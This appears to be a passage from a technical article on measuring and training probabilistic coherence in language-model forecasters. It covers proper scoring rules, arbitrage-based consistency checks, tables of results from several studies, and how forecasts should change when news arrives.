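*Revealed Rationality* (2026) sets out Bruno de Finetti's general theorem from the 1930s that forecasts are coherent if and only if no combination of bets can guarantee the forecaster a loss. Researchers can calculate the size of the guaranteed loss with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and so measure incoherence without waiting for any event to resolve.

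### What a proper score does about contradictions

A proper score also penalizes the forecaster who gave 0.6 both to the bill passing and to it not passing. Whether or not the bill passes, one forecast is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so the total Brier loss is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 always give a total loss of 0.50.

In general, if the two forecasts sum to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each lowers the total loss by d²/2, whatever the outcome. For a sum of 1.1, the saving is only 0.005. Knowing more about the event lowers the loss far more. If the bill's true chance is 0.8, moving from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the expected total from 0.50 to 0.32. This saving of 0.18 is nine times the 0.02 saved by removing the original contradiction.

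The penalty for contradiction is also indirect, because the reward for each forecast depends only on that forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 0.6 that the bill will pass earns the same reward whether the model gives its failure a probability of 0.4 or 0.6. Training removes the contradiction only by making both forecasts more accurate, and it can do that directly only if it covers both questions. If every training question asks whether something will happen, training never scores the model's answers about whether something will not happen.

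*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that the bill example holds generally. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better total score in every possible outcome. If a set is coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every outcome. The proof assumes that the total score is the sum of the scores on each question. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the result holds under much weaker conditions.

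The theorem guarantees that the adjustment lowers the total squared error, but it can still make an individual forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 to the candidate winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. If the true chances are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it less accurate, although the total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

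### Ten consistency checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned these rules into a test. Their software takes forecasting questions, writes related ones, asks a model each question separately, and uses two measures of how far the answers are from coherent.

The arbitrage measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a market that pays by the log score. It equals the guaranteed improvement in total log score from switching to the best coherent forecasts. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation give a value of about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, but their value is nearly six times as large because the log score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

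The frequentist measure allows for noise, since even a forecaster who estimated each probability by running a simulation many times would get slightly inconsistent answers by chance. The measure is the number of standard deviations between the model's answers and what such a forecaster would give.

The table shows the correlation between arbitrage violations and Brier scores across the models tested, on questions from forecasting sites and on questions written from news articles. A positive correlation means that more inconsistent models tended to be less accurate. The last column gives the share of checks that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, failed on the forecasting-site questions.

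| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and "not A" sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| A reworded question gets the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| A is no likelier than anything it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| "A and B" fits the forecasts for A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| "A or B" fits the forecasts for A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
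| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| A equals its average over whether B happens | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 | – |

The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities tracked accuracy best, perhaps because passing them requires some idea of how one event affects another. The negation check tracked accuracy poorly on the news questions, where the more consistent models were, if anything, less accurate.

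Part of the correlation arises because stronger models do better in general. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the arbitrage measure's 0.62 and 0.49. The frequentist measure correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. The researchers caution that they tested a limited selection of models.

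*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing answers from the same model. Its questions are about invented records, for which Potash could calculate the right probability. For example, if a source has a 70% chance of being careful, and its report is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.4 if it is careless, the report has a 0.75 chance of being true. Potash asked seven current models for each of these numbers separately and compared each model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Some of this correlation is automatic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the right probability.

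The gaps averaged less than two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had larger gaps, with the same average size. GLM's mostly changed with the wording of the question, so averaging several answers would shrink them, while more of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning did not help, as the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer and three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

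Paleka and colleagues also tried to enforce consistency at the time of forecasting. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, then reports the coherent forecasts that a trader would bet on. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy. It doesn't guarantee coherence even on the checks it uses. If three wordings of a question get forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, adjusting the first against the second gives about 0.55, and the second against the third about 0.65.

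### Consistency after forecast training

Chandak and colleagues ran the ten checks on OpenForecaster8B, using questions about events up to 2028 and no news articles. Its training had rewarded accuracy and calibration but not consistency. In the main text of their paper, they report that training improved the arbitrage measure by 44% and the frequentist measure by 19%, but the overall gains they report in the appendix are much smaller.

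| Check | Change in arbitrage violations | Change in frequentist violations |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" fits A and B | −75% | −42% |
| A is no likelier than what it implies | −67% | −39% |
| Reworded question | −33% | −17% |
| "A or B" fits A and B | −12% | +28% |
| A and "not A" sum to 1 | +46% | +37% |
| All ten | −15% | −4% |

The appendix's figures of 15% and 4% are safer to use because they match the averages of its ten separate results. By these figures, training for accuracy made forecasts only slightly more consistent overall and made them violate the simplest rule more badly.

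One possible reason is that few training questions were yes-or-no, and the reward never compared a question with its negation. If training taught the model to lower its probabilities in general, the forecasts for an event and its negation could sum to less than 1. The paper gives the size of the violations but not their direction, so its results don't show whether this happened.

### Rewarding consistency directly

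Yuan, Alur and colleagues included consistency in the training objective. They started with forecasts and short written reasons from GPT-5.1, which could search the web. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote each question's negation, a chain of narrower and broader versions and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must occur. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read all the forecasts and reasons for a group of questions and revised each forecast.

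Its training loss had three parts with nearly equal weight:

- the Brier score on the original questions
- a penalty for breaking the rules that link the questions in a group
- a penalty for moving far from GPT-5.1's forecasts

The second part does not require outcomes, so it can cover generated questions whose answers nobody has recorded. The revised forecast is the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" without writing any reasoning, so the researchers could adjust this probability directly instead of using reinforcement learning.

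The table compares versions of the method on 1,587 later questions from ForecastBench. All figures are changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The third column covers forecasts that should sum to 1, and the fourth covers forecasts for narrower and broader versions of an event.

| Method | Brier score | Sums | Narrower and broader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
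| No consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No written reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten attempts at one question, no related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts, no training | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |

The consistency penalty made forecasts much more consistent and did not clearly reduce accuracy, but the Brier score improved just as much without the penalty. Giving the model related questions improved accuracy only slightly more than giving it ten attempts at the same question. The improvement depended on access to the written reasons. Without them, the model could still make the numbers agree, but it had much less basis for choosing which number to change.

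Training on the Brier score without the consistency penalty still removed about half of the violations in the sums. The effect was larger than in OpenForecaster8B, probably because the model could see the forecasts for related questions together. Simply replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, as one would expect from the election example.

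### Coherent without being informative, and the reverse

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks for negation, rewording and averaging over whether another event happens. It fails when asked about each candidate in a three-way election, because its forecasts sum to 150%. Assigning each candidate one third would be coherent but would still not indicate who is likely to win.

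Training can make a model's forecasts consistent with one another without making them accurate. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on true-or-false facts, with a penalty equal to the profit that a bettor could guarantee against its answers. On statements and their negations, the median profit fell from 0.24 per unit staked to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, this was partly because the model stopped distinguishing true statements from false ones, and its accuracy on a reasoning test fell to chance. The model collapsed either to answering 0.5 to everything or to giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

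Adding a Brier score on statements of known truth prevented collapse in eight of ten runs. Those eight averaged 84.8% accuracy on new facts, against 83.2% for ordinary training. The Brier score alone, without the betting penalty, cut the profit on negations by more than half. It did not make answers more consistent when the same question was asked in another language and format, because no part of the score compared the two answers.

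Forecasts that are calibrated but inconsistent with one another are also common. The program described earlier, which always forecasts the base rate of 0.3, would give 0.3 to an event and 0.3 to its negation. If tickets paying $1 were priced at those forecasts, a bettor could buy one on each outcome for 60 cents in total and be certain to collect $1.

Even GPT-5.1, a capable model, gave inconsistent forecasts for events and their negations. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the questions that Yuan, Alur and colleagues used, but 0.176 on the negations of those questions. A coherent forecaster would score the same on both, because forecasts of p for an event and 1 − p for its negation have the same error. The root-mean-square difference between 1 and the sum of GPT-5.1's two forecasts was about 0.22. After the full training, the Brier scores were 0.138 and 0.141, and this difference fell to about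 0.07.

Calibration and coherence are only loosely related. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained for calibration could still be highly confident in two contradictory short answers.

### Changing a forecast when news arrives

Forecasts of the same event made on different dates should also be consistent. If a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.6 expects next week's news to move the forecast to 0.7 on average, the forecast should already be 0.7. If the news is equally likely to be good or bad, and good news would raise the forecast from 0.6 to 0.8, bad news should lower it to 0.4. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It means nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change from the current forecast.

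He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models have this property while they reason. A second model read each reasoning trace and estimated the probability the first model gave the event at the beginning and at the end. The starting estimate usually predicted the change, with high estimates tending to rise and low ones to fall. This pattern appeared across many models and prompts, and forecasting questions were among the worst affected. The researchers call it belief entrenchment. It resembles hedgehog-like reasoning, in which the argument mostly strengthens the opening view.

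The pattern could also have a harmless cause. If a model reflexively hedges near 0.5 and then corrects this through reasoning, its estimates will also move predictably away from 0.5. He et al. found that stronger entrenchment was associated with worse Brier scores, which suggests that correcting hedges is not the main explanation.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, studied how models' forecasts change in response to actual news. They collected 1,613 pairs, each consisting of a Metaculus question and a news headline, and asked six small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) for a forecast with and without the headline. They compared each change in a model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period, because the final outcome does not show how far a forecast should have moved on that day's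 news.

The best model matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) in 35% of cases, about what random guessing among three options would achieve. When the researchers asked only for the direction, without a probability, the best result rose to 49%. They conclude that models often get the direction right but move too little, which overstates the models' accuracy on direction. After reading the headline, every model's confidence was on average further from the crowd's than before.

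The two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd slightly less when given every headline since the question opened instead of only the latest. Showing models the crowd's forecast made no measurable difference. Versions with reasoning training agreed with the crowd more than ordinary ones did. The larger Qwen model matched the crowd's direction in 35% of cases with reasoning training and 26% without it.

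The method probably made the models look less responsive than they were. The models gave forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a move from 60% to 65%, which is the researchers' example of a sensible update. The models are also small and old by current standards, and none had been trained to forecast.

Ye and colleagues trained on several dates. In principle this should help, since forecasts that are right on each date, given the evidence so far, will also change by the right amount between dates. But their reward scores each date separately, so it penalizes an update of the wrong size only through the errors in the forecasts themselves.
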